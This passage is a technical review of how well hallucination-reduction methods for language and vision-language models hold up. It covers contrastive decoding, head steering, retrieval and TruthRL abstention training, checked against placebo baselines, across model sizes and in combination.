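Part of ROSE's gain could come from its longer prompts. Intention analysis, which is meant to stop misuse and does not contrast predictions, raised MC1 by 10.2 points on Llama 3.1 8B, nearly three quarters of ROSE's gain. On the 70B model, however, it raised MC1 by only 3.1 points.

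## Tests against placebo interventions

Da Silva and colleagues reproduced most of DoLa's inflated MC2 gain by adding the same constant to every token score. The constant carries no information about truth, so it served as a placebo control, which has a method's side effects but lacks the ingredient said to make it work. If a placebo raises scores as much as the method does, the method's gain probably didn't come from the claimed mechanism.

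Suppose a method scores better only because it makes a model say "Yes" more often, on a test where the model says "No" too often. Its gain on a stronger base model then depends on how biased that model is towards "No", and a model without the bias gains nothing, however much it hallucinates. The gains from two such methods are also unlikely to add up, since the first may already have removed the bias.

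The most thorough placebo tests concern three methods for models that read images. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the picture, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction to the prompt, and Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Introspective Decoding*, proposed SID, which keeps only the parts of the picture that the model pays least attention to. Each method compares this degraded run with a normal one and scores a token $y$ by

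$$(1+\alpha)\,z(y) - \alpha\,z'(y),$$

where $z$ is the token's score in the normal run, $z'$ its score in the degraded run, and $\alpha$ is usually 1. The degraded run should hallucinate more, so subtracting it should remove hallucinations. All three methods also use the plausibility filter from text contrastive decoding, which usually drops any token less than a tenth as probable as the top one.

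### A push towards "Yes"

"Yes" is the right answer to half the questions in POPE, the yes-or-no test of object hallucination. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, ran it on LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding. On COCO photographs, with absent objects chosen at random, the plain model answered "Yes" 39.2 percent of the time. VCD raised this to 46.4 percent, and accuracy rose from 87.1 to 88.6 percent. On a harder set from another collection, GQA, the plain model already answered "Yes" 54 percent of the time. VCD raised this to 63.3 percent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78 percent.

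These figures imply that, for every hundred questions on the COCO set, VCD cut overlooked objects from about 12 to 7.5 but raised hallucinated objects from about 1 to 4. Accuracy therefore rose even though hallucinations almost quadrupled.

The cause is the degraded run's bias towards "No". With noise added to the picture, the model answered "Yes" only 28.2 percent of the time, because it missed objects instead of inventing them. Subtracting that run therefore pushes the answer towards "Yes".

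Yin and colleagues built two placebos that push the model toward answering "Yes". One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. The table shows changes in accuracy on COCO, in percentage points, first with randomly chosen absent objects and then with adversarial ones, which often appear in similar scenes.

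| Intervention | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +1.5 / −1.7 | +2.5 / −0.5 | +1.8 / +0.5 |
| SID | +0.8 / −1.3 | +0.5 / −1.4 | +0.6 / −0.8 |
| Placebo prompt | +0.5 / +0.1 | +3.5 / +0.2 | +1.4 / +0.1 |
| Placebo rule for close calls | +2.5 / 0.0 | +3.3 / −0.4 | +2.3 / +0.8 |

The rule for close calls did better than VCD and SID in all six comparisons. On GQA and a third collection, A-OKVQA, where the two LLaVA models were less biased towards "No", VCD lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons.

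### Does the correction know what to correct?

A method and a placebo can have similar scores but work differently, so Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the correction itself in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. Out of 9,000 POPE questions about COCO pictures, they examined those that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered with "Yes", about 260 wrongly and 3,453 correctly. A useful correction should push the wrong answers away from "Yes" more than the right ones. Their selectivity score is the chance that it does so for a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right answer, so 0.5 means no selectivity. The table gives the shifts in log-odds, with positive numbers for shifts towards "Yes".

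| Method | Selectivity | Average shift, wrong "Yes" | Average shift, right "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 |

VCD's selectivity was indistinguishable from chance, and VCD pushed 96.5 percent of the hallucinations further towards "Yes". ICD's shifts were too small to matter against the model's typical margin of 3.16 between "Yes" and "No". The test could have detected a selective effect, because a correction built from a probe for the object's presence scored about 0.89. Bendre and colleagues found that the degraded runs still carried much of the information about whether the object was there, so most of that information cancelled in the subtraction.

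They then replaced the correction with one constant for all 9,000 questions. The best constant reached 86.86 percent accuracy, compared with 85.49 for greedy decoding, 85.04 for both VCD and ICD, and 85.89 for SID. They chose this constant using the same questions they tested it on, which favours it slightly. In a stricter test, they used each method's own average shift as the constant. VCD's accuracy rose from 85.04 to 86.48 percent and SID's from 85.89 to 86.43, while ICD's fell by 0.11 points. Varying the correction from question to question therefore lowered accuracy for VCD and SID.

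Bendre and colleagues conclude that no method separates hallucinations from correct answers, which seems too strong for SID. Its selectivity is clearly above chance, and it pushed correct answers towards "Yes" by 1.5 log-odds more than wrong ones. They also object that hallucination explains less than 3 percent of the variation in SID's shifts, but that share would be fairly low even for a good correction, because only 7 percent of the "Yes" answers were hallucinations. SID seems to distinguish the two weakly, but this does little good because it pushes nearly all answers towards "Yes".

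### Sampling as a weak baseline

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* compared VCD with direct sampling, which picks each token at random according to its probability. This is an odd baseline for yes-or-no questions. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA gives the right answer, "No", a probability of 91.2 percent and "Yes" 8.8 percent. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token, always answers correctly here, while sampling is wrong 8.8 percent of the time. VCD's plausibility filter removes "Yes" because it is less than a tenth as probable as "No", so sampling then gives the greedy answer even without the contrastive step. The original VCD paper had already noted that the filter often leaves a single token.

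Yin and colleagues tested the filter alone on GQA. It raised accuracy by 1.4 points over plain sampling, averaged over three models and three kinds of absent object. With the filter included, VCD gained 2.0 points, SID 1.2 and ICD 0.9. The filter therefore accounts for all of the gain from SID and ICD but only about 70 percent of VCD's, less than the "nearly all" that Yin and colleagues claim.

VCD's remaining gain may be another form of the same side effect. If the normal run favours "No" by 2 log-odds and the less certain degraded run by 1, the formula gives 3, which raises the probability of "No" from 88 to 95 percent. This makes sampling more like greedy decoding even when the filter removes nothing. Plain greedy decoding beat sampled VCD by about 4 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

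Bendre and colleagues found the same confusion in captions. The table gives their sentence-level CHAIR scores on 500 COCO pictures. Each score is the percentage of captions that mention at least one object that isn't in the picture.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
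| Sampling with the filter only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

SID scores lower than greedy decoding on all three models, by 1.8 points on LLaVA, the weakest, and by 6.8 and 3.8 points on the newer models. The LLaVA difference is within the noise, because each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Compared with sampling, SID gains 5.6 points on LLaVA and only 1.6 and 0.3 on the newer models. On its own, this second comparison would suggest that SID works but helps less as the base model improves.

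In another placebo test, on LLaVA only, Bendre and colleagues kept the filter but replaced the contrast with random Gaussian noise of the same average and spread. The noise matched to VCD scored 51.4 (lower is better), compared with 57.2 for VCD, and the noise matched to SID scored 51.5, compared with 51.8 for SID. Both noise scores are slightly better than the 53.4 for the filter alone, but this gap is probably chance, since random noise shouldn't help. It is safer to conclude that the noise did better than VCD and no worse than SID.

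The contrast also distinguishes real objects from hallucinated ones to some extent in captions. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, SID raised the scores of real objects more than those of hallucinated ones on all three models. Only such differences affect the probabilities, because raising every token's score equally leaves them unchanged. The difference was still too small for SID to beat greedy decoding.

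### Fewer hallucinations, fewer objects

A method can also lower its CHAIR score by making the model mention fewer objects. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six methods on three 7B models, with greedy decoding as the baseline, and measured object recall, the share of objects in the picture that each caption mentioned. The table gives the sentence-level CHAIR score, then object recall, both in percent, for four of the methods. CAAC adjusts the model's attention to the picture, while CEI and AFTER change its internal states.

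| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-NeXT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 46.6 / 79.6 | 50.8 / 75.7 | 33.0 / 64.7 |
| VCD | 53.8 / 80.0 | 59.2 / 74.8 | 42.6 / 69.9 |
| CAAC | 38.2 / 74.4 | 38.6 / 72.8 | 30.0 / 64.8 |
| CEI | 31.0 / 68.6 | 30.4 / 69.2 | 30.6 / 64.5 |
| AFTER | 39.6 / 76.5 | 30.6 / 69.4 | 25.8 / 62.9 |

VCD increased hallucinations on all three models. The other three methods reduced them, but recall fell by 3 to 11 points on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Similarly, contrastive decoding of text made Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers true more often but less informative.

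Fazli and colleagues call this risk suppression, and say that none of the methods lowered hallucination while raising informativeness. But in their own results on AMBER, another captioning test, AFTER lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 31.3 to 30.3 percent and raised the share of objects it mentioned from 48.7 to 51.4 percent. *Self-Correcting Decoding with Generative Feedback for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) makes a larger claim for another method, reporting captions that had fewer hallucinations but were longer and covered more objects than with regular decoding.

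A method that lowers recall can still be useful. If CEI made LLaVA-1.5 drop objects at random, the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated would stay the same. That share fell from 14.8 to 9.5 percent, so the dropped objects were hallucinated more often than average. A suitable placebo would be the plain model prompted to mention only objects it is sure of, but Fazli and colleagues didn't test one.

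LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated least before any method was applied, and CAAC and CEI gained much less on it. CEI gained 2.4 points, compared with 15.6 on LLaVA-1.5 and 20.4 on InstructBLIP. It cut LLaVA-NeXT's error rate by 7 percent, compared with 33 and 40 percent for the other two, so the lower starting error rate doesn't fully explain the smaller gain. The loss of recall also almost disappeared, which suggests that CEI simply changed this model's captions less. AFTER gained about 7 points on both LLaVA models, so it doesn't fit this pattern. Fazli and colleagues, who invented CAAC and CEI, mostly kept the default settings chosen by each method's inventors.

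They also ran MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions on perception, reasoning, science and mathematics that require looking at the picture. Changes in average accuracy ranged from −3.7 to +1.8 points, and no method improved all three models. Many of these changes are within the noise, but they provide no evidence that models that hallucinate fewer objects understand pictures better.

### Steering at randomly chosen heads

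For text, placebo tests of inference-time intervention (ITI), which steers selected attention heads, have been more favourable. When Li and colleagues steered along a random direction instead of a "truthful" one, LLaMA-7B's true-and-informative score rose only from 30.5 to 31.2, far less than with ITI. But a placebo should disturb the model about as much as the method does, and the random direction changed the model's predictions less than a tenth as much as ITI did. *SteerCheck* (2026) raises a related problem, that a supposedly random direction can retain part of the direction it is meant to replace.

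Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, kept ITI's procedure for finding directions but varied which heads they steered. In Alpaca-7B, on which ITI had worked well, they compared the 16 heads that ITI's probes selected with 16 random sets of the same size. Steering the selected heads gave much better results on TruthfulQA ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect. This seems to support the idea that the selected heads are where the model represents truth.

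They then replaced ITI's simple push with an edit trained to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely. With trained edits, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to an edit trained across all the heads. Of 24 randomly chosen heads, each edited alone, 5 worked about as well as the full edit, and none of those 5 had scored well on the probes.

ITI's gain therefore holds up in the test with random heads, unlike VCD's gain on POPE, but the explanation that truthfulness is stored in particular heads does not. The trained edits are more flexible than ITI, so they show what editing a location can achieve, not what ITI does there. They were also trained on 60 percent of TruthfulQA's questions and may have taught the model the style of answer the benchmark rewards. Two methods that edit different heads may still change behaviour in the same way, so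 editing separate locations is no evidence that their gains will add up.

### Replies and newer methods

The VCD, ICD and SID teams don't seem to have published a reply to these critiques. The closest thing to a defence is a 2024 table by Huo and colleagues, which predates the critiques and partly supports them. On POPE with random absent objects, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 88.8 percent with plain greedy decoding, about a point more than with greedy VCD or ICD. Without the plausibility filter, sampled VCD and ICD did worse than plain sampling.

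SID did better in that table. It beat plain sampling even without the filter, and with greedy decoding it raised accuracy on the adversarial questions from 79.3 to 83.3 percent. Yin and colleagues found that SID lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for the same model on the same kind of questions, but their plain model already scored 83.6, so the set-ups must differ. Judging by Huo and colleagues' scores, SID reduced the share of "Yes" answers from about 58 to 45 percent. A push towards "Yes" therefore can't explain the gain in accuracy, although a constant push towards "No" might.

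Some newer papers still use sampling as the baseline. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Internal Fact-based Contrastive Decoding* (2025) reports gains of up to 7.7 points over sampling. In *SDCD* (2026), a new contrastive method raises LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the random COCO questions from 82.9 to 85.9 percent. That is still below the 87.1 and 88.8 percent that Yin and Huo and their colleagues measured for plain greedy decoding. The paper also credits the method with correcting one model's tendency to say "No" too often, which adding a constant could also do.

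Other papers have adopted the stricter baseline. *Revisit What You See* (2025) uses greedy decoding for every method it compares. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) repeats its LLaVA-1.5 experiments with greedy decoding, and its own method still has the lowest CHAIR scores. In *SAKED* (2026), the average sentence-level CHAIR score falls from 42.8 with greedy decoding to 35.0 with the paper's method. The switch from sampling to greedy decoding can't explain these gains, but each paper tested its own method, and the gains could still come from more cautious captions.

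The critiques also cover a narrow range of models and errors. Nearly all the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and one has 13 billion. None of the placebo tests covers a frontier model of 2026, and Bendre and colleagues measured selectivity on a single model. The image studies mostly count objects, and CHAIR covers only 80 object categories, so these studies would largely miss corrections to colours, positions or relations between objects.

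## Retrieval, added reasoning and abstention on weaker and stronger models

Retrieval adds text, reasoning adds computation, and abstention adds the option of not answering, so their gains may change differently from those of decoding and steering methods as base models improve. In experiments so far, the gains from retrieval and abstention mostly shrink in points. The gains from retrieval depend heavily on which facts the stronger model has learned. Some forms of added computation help stronger models more than weaker ones.

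### Well-known and obscure facts

Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA, a test of about 14,000 questions on subjects from famous to obscure, with popularity measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. They tested ten models, the smallest with 1.3 billion parameters and the largest GPT-3. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular subjects. Overall, GPT-3 answered about 35 percent of questions correctly and the 20B GPT-Neo model 25 percent. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3 scored 19 percent, the 20B model 16 percent and a 6B model 15 percent.

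The researchers then gave each model one paragraph retrieved from Wikipedia. A 2.7B model with this paragraph beat GPT-3 without it. GPT-3 gained 7 points with retrieval, which fixed 17 answers per hundred questions (26 percent of its wrong answers) and spoiled 10 (29 percent of its right ones). At these rates, the break-even error rate is 53 percent, so a model that already answered more than 47 percent of the questions correctly would do worse with retrieval.

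A better search system could change both rates. The retrieved paragraph contained a right answer for 88 percent of the questions where retrieval corrected the model, but for only 14 percent of those where it turned a right answer wrong. Another remedy is to retrieve only when the model is likely to need it. Mallen and colleagues did this by using a passage only if the subject's popularity was below a threshold. Their best selective system scored 46.5 percent, 5.3 points more than the best system that treated all questions alike. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less from selective retrieval because their memory was more reliable than the passage on only a few questions.

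A stronger model has no such advantage on recent events, because the answer didn't exist when its training ended. *FreshLLMs* (2023) describes FreshPrompt, a prompt for these questions that lists search results in chronological order with their sources and dates. It also includes worked examples of choosing the most relevant and up-to-date evidence. Huang points out that search results can still be outdated or misleading. Context-aware decoding can make this worse. If a passage contains a wrong date, the method may boost that date, since it is the token that depends most on the passage.

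### Varying the model and the collection together

*Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval from a collection of web pages on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. With 22 million pages, retrieval fixed between 16 and 21 percent of the Natural Questions that each model had missed without it, roughly the same share at every size. This share leaves out questions that a model answered correctly without retrieval but got wrong with it, so it doesn't measure the net gain.

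The table shows what happened to accuracy, in percent, when they enlarged the collection from 22 to 264 million pages.

| Model | Natural Questions | Relative error reduction | TriviaQA | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.7 → 25.1 | 10% | 37.2 → 49.1 | 19% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.7 → 31.3 | 10% | 49.8 → 61.2 | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5 → 34.9 | 9% | 59.8 → 70.8 | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.2 → 35.8 | 8% | 62.9 → 73.3 | 28% |
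| Qwen3-14B | 32.5 → 37.7 | 8% | 66.6 → 75.3 | 26% |

The gain is smaller for larger models on both tests, falling from 8.4 to 5.2 points and from 11.9 to 8.7 points. The relative error reduction falls slightly on Natural Questions but rises on TriviaQA, so the larger collection is not much less effective for larger models.

The table doesn't support Ning and colleagues' conclusion that mid-sized models benefit most from a larger collection. They base it partly on how much larger the collection must be for each model to match the next size up. On Natural Questions, the 0.6B model needed six times as many pages and the 4B model only twice as many. But the 4B model started only 1.8 points behind the next size, while the 0.6B model started 7.1 points behind.

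They also found that the 14B model used passages less efficiently than the 1.7B and 4B models. Their measure divides the fix rate by the share of all questions for which the passages contain an answer. The questions that a 14B model misses are probably about rarer facts, which the passages are less likely to cover. The 14B model could therefore score lower even if it read the passages as well as the smaller models did.

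Some other evidence suggests that medium-sized models benefit most from retrieval. *SePer* (2025) reports this for several question-answering tests, and suggests that medium-sized models store less knowledge than large ones but use retrieved passages better than small ones. *M4-RAG* (2025) tested models on questions about images in many languages, and found that models above a certain size did as well or better without retrieval. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, kept gaining from retrieval at larger sizes than other models did.

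The best-controlled experiment uses the smallest models. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained their own models, with 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on text from a single web collection. They varied the amount of training text and the amount of text available for retrieval, and fitted the formula

$$L = P - \frac{C\,\log(1+\eta\, r)}{n^{\delta}\,(t/10)^{\zeta}}.$$

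The loss $L$ falls as the model gives the right answer a higher probability. $P$ is the loss without retrieval, $n$ the number of parameters in billions, $t$ the number of training tokens per parameter, and $r$ the number of tokens available for retrieval, also in billions. The other letters are fitted constants. If $\delta$ is positive, retrieval helps larger models less. For Natural Questions, $\delta$ was 0.60, so a model ten times as large, with the same number of training tokens per parameter, would gain a quarter as much from the same retrieval collection. On seven of the nine tests, retrieval reduced the loss more for smaller models and for models with fewer training tokens per parameter.

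On the multiple-choice tests, by contrast, larger and longer-trained models generally gained more accuracy. Both results can be true because a passage can make the right answer more probable without making it the most probable. In an invented example, a passage raises a weak model's probability for the right answer from 1 to 4 percent and for a wrong one from 2 to 6 percent. The loss falls a lot, but the model still picks the wrong answer. In the same example, a strong model's probability for the right answer rises from 30 to 40 percent, and for the leading wrong one it falls from 35 to 30 percent. Its loss falls less, but it now answers correctly.

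Singh and colleagues also let models retrieve text they had already been trained on. For models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, this produced 72 to 92 percent of the gain from retrieving unseen text. Retrieval therefore does more than supply new facts, and it may also help a model state facts it has partly learned, as DoLa and inference-time intervention try to do.

### When a passage spoils a right answer

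*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) counted separately the wrong answers that retrieval corrected and the right answers that it spoiled. It used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, and compared ordinary search with passages chosen because they contained the answer. This table covers the 756 questions for which such a passage existed. Figures are percentages, except net gains, which are in percentage points.

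| Model | Right without retrieval | Search: fix / harm rate | Net gain | Answer in passage: fix / harm rate | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 4.6 / 64.0 | −1.6 | 10.0 / 57.0 | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.6 | 6.2 / 53.6 | −1.9 | 12.8 / 45.6 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.5 | 8.0 / 51.2 | −3.0 | 14.6 / 41.6 | +4.2 |

Larger models fixed more errors and made a smaller share of right answers wrong, but the net result did not improve steadily with size. The 7B model had twice as many right answers to lose as the 1.5B model, which cancelled out its better rates.

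The harm rates are probably much higher than they would be in ordinary use. Pandey compressed these models to 4 bits per parameter, and his collection held only about 2 percent of Wikipedia. For the full set of questions, ordinary search put an answer among its top five passages only 16 percent of the time. He also required an exact match with the reference answer, which penalises a right answer given in a full sentence. Looser scoring would raise the 7B model's fix rate from 14.6 to about 21 percent. When the passage contained the answer, about a quarter of that model's failures were refusals, which aren't hallucinations.

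In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with Qwen2.5-7B. Retrieval raised its accuracy from 27.7 to 50.1 percent on Natural Questions and from 24.6 to 43.8 percent on HotpotQA. They also tested a model of almost the same size that was more accurate without retrieval. The table gives averages over four tests, in percent, without and with retrieval.

| Model | Right | False | Declined |
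|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7 → 38.6 | 61.4 → 46.5 | 15.9 → 14.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 → 37.7 | 53.1 → 54.1 | 14.8 → 8.2 |

Without passages, Llama led by over 9 points, but with them the two models were about equally accurate. The passages seem to have largely replaced each model's stored knowledge, so the model with less of it gained almost three times as much. Parameter count can't explain this difference.

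Retrieval also made Llama decline to answer less often, and its false answers increased slightly. The effect was largest on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. Accuracy there, which counts only right answers, improved from 10.5 to 12.5 percent, even though false answers rose from 64.7 to 73.0 percent.

### More computation without new information

Mallen and colleagues also tested GenRead, in which the model writes a background passage and then answers from it. Smaller models gained little or nothing, while GPT-3 gained considerably, especially the newer version. The gains were therefore larger on stronger models, which makes sense if a self-written passage can only contain facts the model has learned. Even with GPT-3, GenRead did poorly on obscure subjects.

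Taking a majority vote among several sampled answers is another way to use more computation. With Llama-3.1-8B, Wei and colleagues found that more samples gave more correct answers, more abstentions and fewer hallucinations. When they trained the model for accuracy alone, the trained versions were somewhat more accurate but almost never abstained, and voting reduced their hallucinations only slightly. With many samples, the trained versions could hallucinate more than the original model. A base model that scores higher because it has learned to always answer may therefore gain less from voting.

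In Sun's controlled study, chain-of-thought prompting helped less as the baseline rose. Yona and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 and 2025 in which more thinking increased hallucinations in models trained to reason at length, and others in which it made such models worse at declining questions they couldn't answer. They attribute this to training that rewards a model for finishing its reasoning with an answer. They also cite two studies from 2025 in which reasoning models expressed their confidence more accurately than other models. A reasoning model could thus judge its uncertainty better and still answer too often.

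### Training a model to decline

Wei and colleagues developed TruthRL to reward abstention directly. During training, the model writes several responses to each question and another language model judges them. A correct answer earns +1, a false one −1 and an abstention 0. Training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

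$$p\cdot(+1) + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p-1.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above one half, so the model should learn to decline to answer when it is more likely to be wrong than right. If abstaining also earned −1, guessing would never be worse than abstaining. Wei and colleagues tested such a two-valued reward with retrieval on Llama-3.1-8B. Average accuracy rose from 37.7 to 52.2 percent, but the model almost stopped abstaining, and 47.7 percent of its answers were false.

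The next table shows results with retrieval on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, by model size. Wei and colleagues used CRAG questions for both training and testing. For most of these models, they report the share of false answers and a truthfulness score (the share of right answers minus the share of false ones). The other figures can be calculated from those two.

| Model | Right | False | Declined | Relative fall in false answers |
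|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.0 → 48.9 | 45.1 → 21.5 | 7.9 → 29.6 | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.1 → 38.1 | 45.4 → 16.2 | 9.5 → 45.7 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.0 → 50.4 | 38.4 → 17.3 | 12.6 → 32.3 | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8 → 56.6 | 43.5 → 19.4 | 7.7 → 24.0 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.2 → 58.2 | 27.1 → 18.2 | 16.7 → 23.6 | 33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.5 → 57.9 | 26.4 → 17.3 | 15.1 → 24.8 | 34% |

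TruthRL reduced false answers by 21 to 29 percentage points in the four smaller models but only by about 9 in the two largest. It removed over half of the false answers in the smaller models and a third in the largest, so it was less effective on the largest models, which also had fewer errors to remove. All six models started with 26 to 45 percent false answers and ended with 16 to 22 percent.

One possible reason is that the reward discourages only answers with less than a 50 percent chance of being right, and a stronger model may give fewer of those before training. Most of its remaining errors would then be fairly confident ones, which this reward doesn't discourage. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation across model sizes, but on Llama-3.1-8B they varied the reward for declining to answer. A reward of +0.5, which moves the threshold to 75 percent, lowered false answers from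 19.4 to 15.8 percent and right answers from 56.6 to 50.5 percent.

After training, false answers averaged over all four tests fell from 54.1 to 18.8 percent for the 8B model and from 28.6 to 21.0 percent for the 70B model. The trained 8B model gave fewer false answers than the trained 70B model, but it was less useful because it also gave fewer right answers, 44.4 percent compared with 50.9 percent.

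TruthRL probably made Qwen2.5-3B withhold answers it would have got right, since the model's accuracy fell by 7 points. This suggests that the method does not make models abstain only when they lack knowledge, as Wei and colleagues claim. The method depends on a good judge. When simple rules replaced the language model as judge during training, the trained Llama-3.1-8B declined 96 percent of CRAG questions and answered none correctly. The rules may have marked so many right answers as wrong that abstaining earned more reward than answering.

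### Knowledge and abstention in deployed models

A model that knows more doesn't necessarily decline more often when it lacks the answer. Wei and colleagues also ran two of OpenAI's commercial models from 2025, o3 and GPT-5, on the same four tests. The scores suggest that every model compared had access to retrieved passages. The last column gives the share of false answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a model that declined all of those questions would score zero.

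| Model | Right | False | Declined | False when not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 66.7 | 32.7 | 0.6 | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 28.3 | 6.6 | 81% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.7 | 28.6 | 20.7 | 58% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with TruthRL | 50.9 | 21.0 | 28.1 | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with TruthRL | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 34% |

The more accurate model abstained more often in some comparisons and less often in others. GPT-5's accuracy was 14 points higher than that of Llama-3.3-70B without TruthRL, but both gave false answers to about 28 percent of questions. GPT-5 was slightly less accurate than o3 but made fewer false statements because it declined more often. Among the Llama models without TruthRL, the larger one was more accurate and also declined more often, so greater knowledge doesn't rule out better abstention.

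This comparison can't show why the models differ. GPT-5 and o3 did not receive TruthRL's training on CRAG questions, and a prompt that encouraged abstention more strongly might have changed their results. Some of the tests are several years old, so a model could lose points for an answer that has since become correct. None of the figures cover the frontier models of 2026.

The error rates that developers publish in system cards for new models have similar limits. Training data, size, tuning and search tools can all change between two releases, so we can't attribute a lower error rate to any one of them. For example, errors with search switched on could fall because the model is better, the search engine is better or the model searches more often. The developer also chooses the test and the settings.

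Yona and colleagues looked at a wider set of models using published results from SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. Most frontier models rarely declined to answer and gave many false answers. The models that were right more often when they answered declined many questions and gave fewer right answers overall. No model came close to combining high accuracy with few false answers.

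How many right answers a stronger model would lose by declining more questions depends on its discrimination, meaning how well it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, cutting errors to 5 percent meant losing about half of the right answers. If discrimination improved to an AUROC of 0.85, the loss would still be about 28 percent. It falls below 5 percent only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which they say is far above what any reported method achieves on knowledge-intensive tasks.

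Without retrieval, TruthRL cut the share of questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered falsely from 53.1 to 20.5 percent on average, while the share it answered correctly fell only from 32.1 to 31.0 percent. The false answers TruthRL removed were probably those where the model's confidence was lowest, so getting from 20 percent to 5 would mean withholding answers with higher confidence, many of which would be right.

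## Experiments that combine methods

A developer can use retrieval, steering and further training together on the same model. Papers often call two such methods "orthogonal" or "complementary", which can mean only that a developer can use both, or that the second method still helps when the first is already in use. The strongest meaning is that the second method adds in full, removing the same share of errors as it would alone. Testing this against the independence prediction requires four scores: the plain model, each method alone, and both together. The experiments below that report all four use open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, most of them from 2023, so their results are weak evidence about the frontier models of 2026.

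### Factuality fine-tuning with DoLa

Tian and colleagues applied DoLa, factuality fine-tuning, or both to two 7B models that they had already trained to write short biographies and answer medical questions. The table covers the version of fine-tuning that checks claims against Wikipedia and shows the percentage of stated facts that were correct.

| Model and task | Start | DoLa | Fine-tuning | Both | Independence prediction |
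|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 56.8 | 75.4 | 81.2 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| Llama-1, medical answers | 63.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 | 76.7 | 66.4 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 70.1 | 69.6 | 89.5 | 86.5 | 89.3 |
| Llama-2, medical answers | 63.5 | 69.0 | 78.3 | 79.4 | 81.6 |

On Llama-1 biographies, DoLa alone gained 18.6 points and fine-tuning alone gained 24.4. If these gains had added up fully, the combination would have reached 99.8 percent, but it reached 86.4 percent. After fine-tuning, DoLa added only 5.2 points. Most of that drop is expected, because the fine-tuned model had fewer errors left to fix. If DoLa had removed the same share of errors as it did alone, it would have added 8.1 points, about 3 more than it did.

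The percentages don't show how much each model wrote. Before fine-tuning, Llama-1 stated 13.8 correct and 12.2 false facts per biography. Fine-tuning raised the correct facts to 14.8 and cut the false ones to 3.8. Adding DoLa to the fine-tuned model lowered both counts, to 12.4 correct and 2.0 false, so it removed more correct facts (2.4) than false ones (1.8).

The other three cases follow no common pattern. On Llama-1 medical answers, DoLa lowered the score on its own but raised it by 6 points after fine-tuning, so the combination scored 10 points higher than independent effects would predict. On Llama-2 biographies, DoLa made almost no difference alone and lowered the fine-tuned model's score from 89.5 to 86.5 percent, with fewer correct facts and more false ones. On Llama-2 medical answers, DoLa's gain fell from 5.5 points alone to 1.1 after fine-tuning.

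Chance could explain much of this variation. The test sets cover 59 people and 50 medical conditions, and nearly all the average fact counts are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each result comes from only 32 answers. In that case, the difference between two percentages has a standard error of about 2 to 3 points, or more if errors cluster in answers about obscure subjects. The shortfall on Llama-1 biographies is therefore small enough to be due to chance, but the gap between 86.4 and 99.8 percent is probably too large.

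DoLa's effect also changed sign between tasks on a third kind of starting model, the chat version of Llama-2, where it gained 5.4 points on biographies and lost 5.4 on medical answers. Apart from the 18.6-point gain, the other nine comparisons in the paper range from −5.4 to +6.0 points and average about 1.

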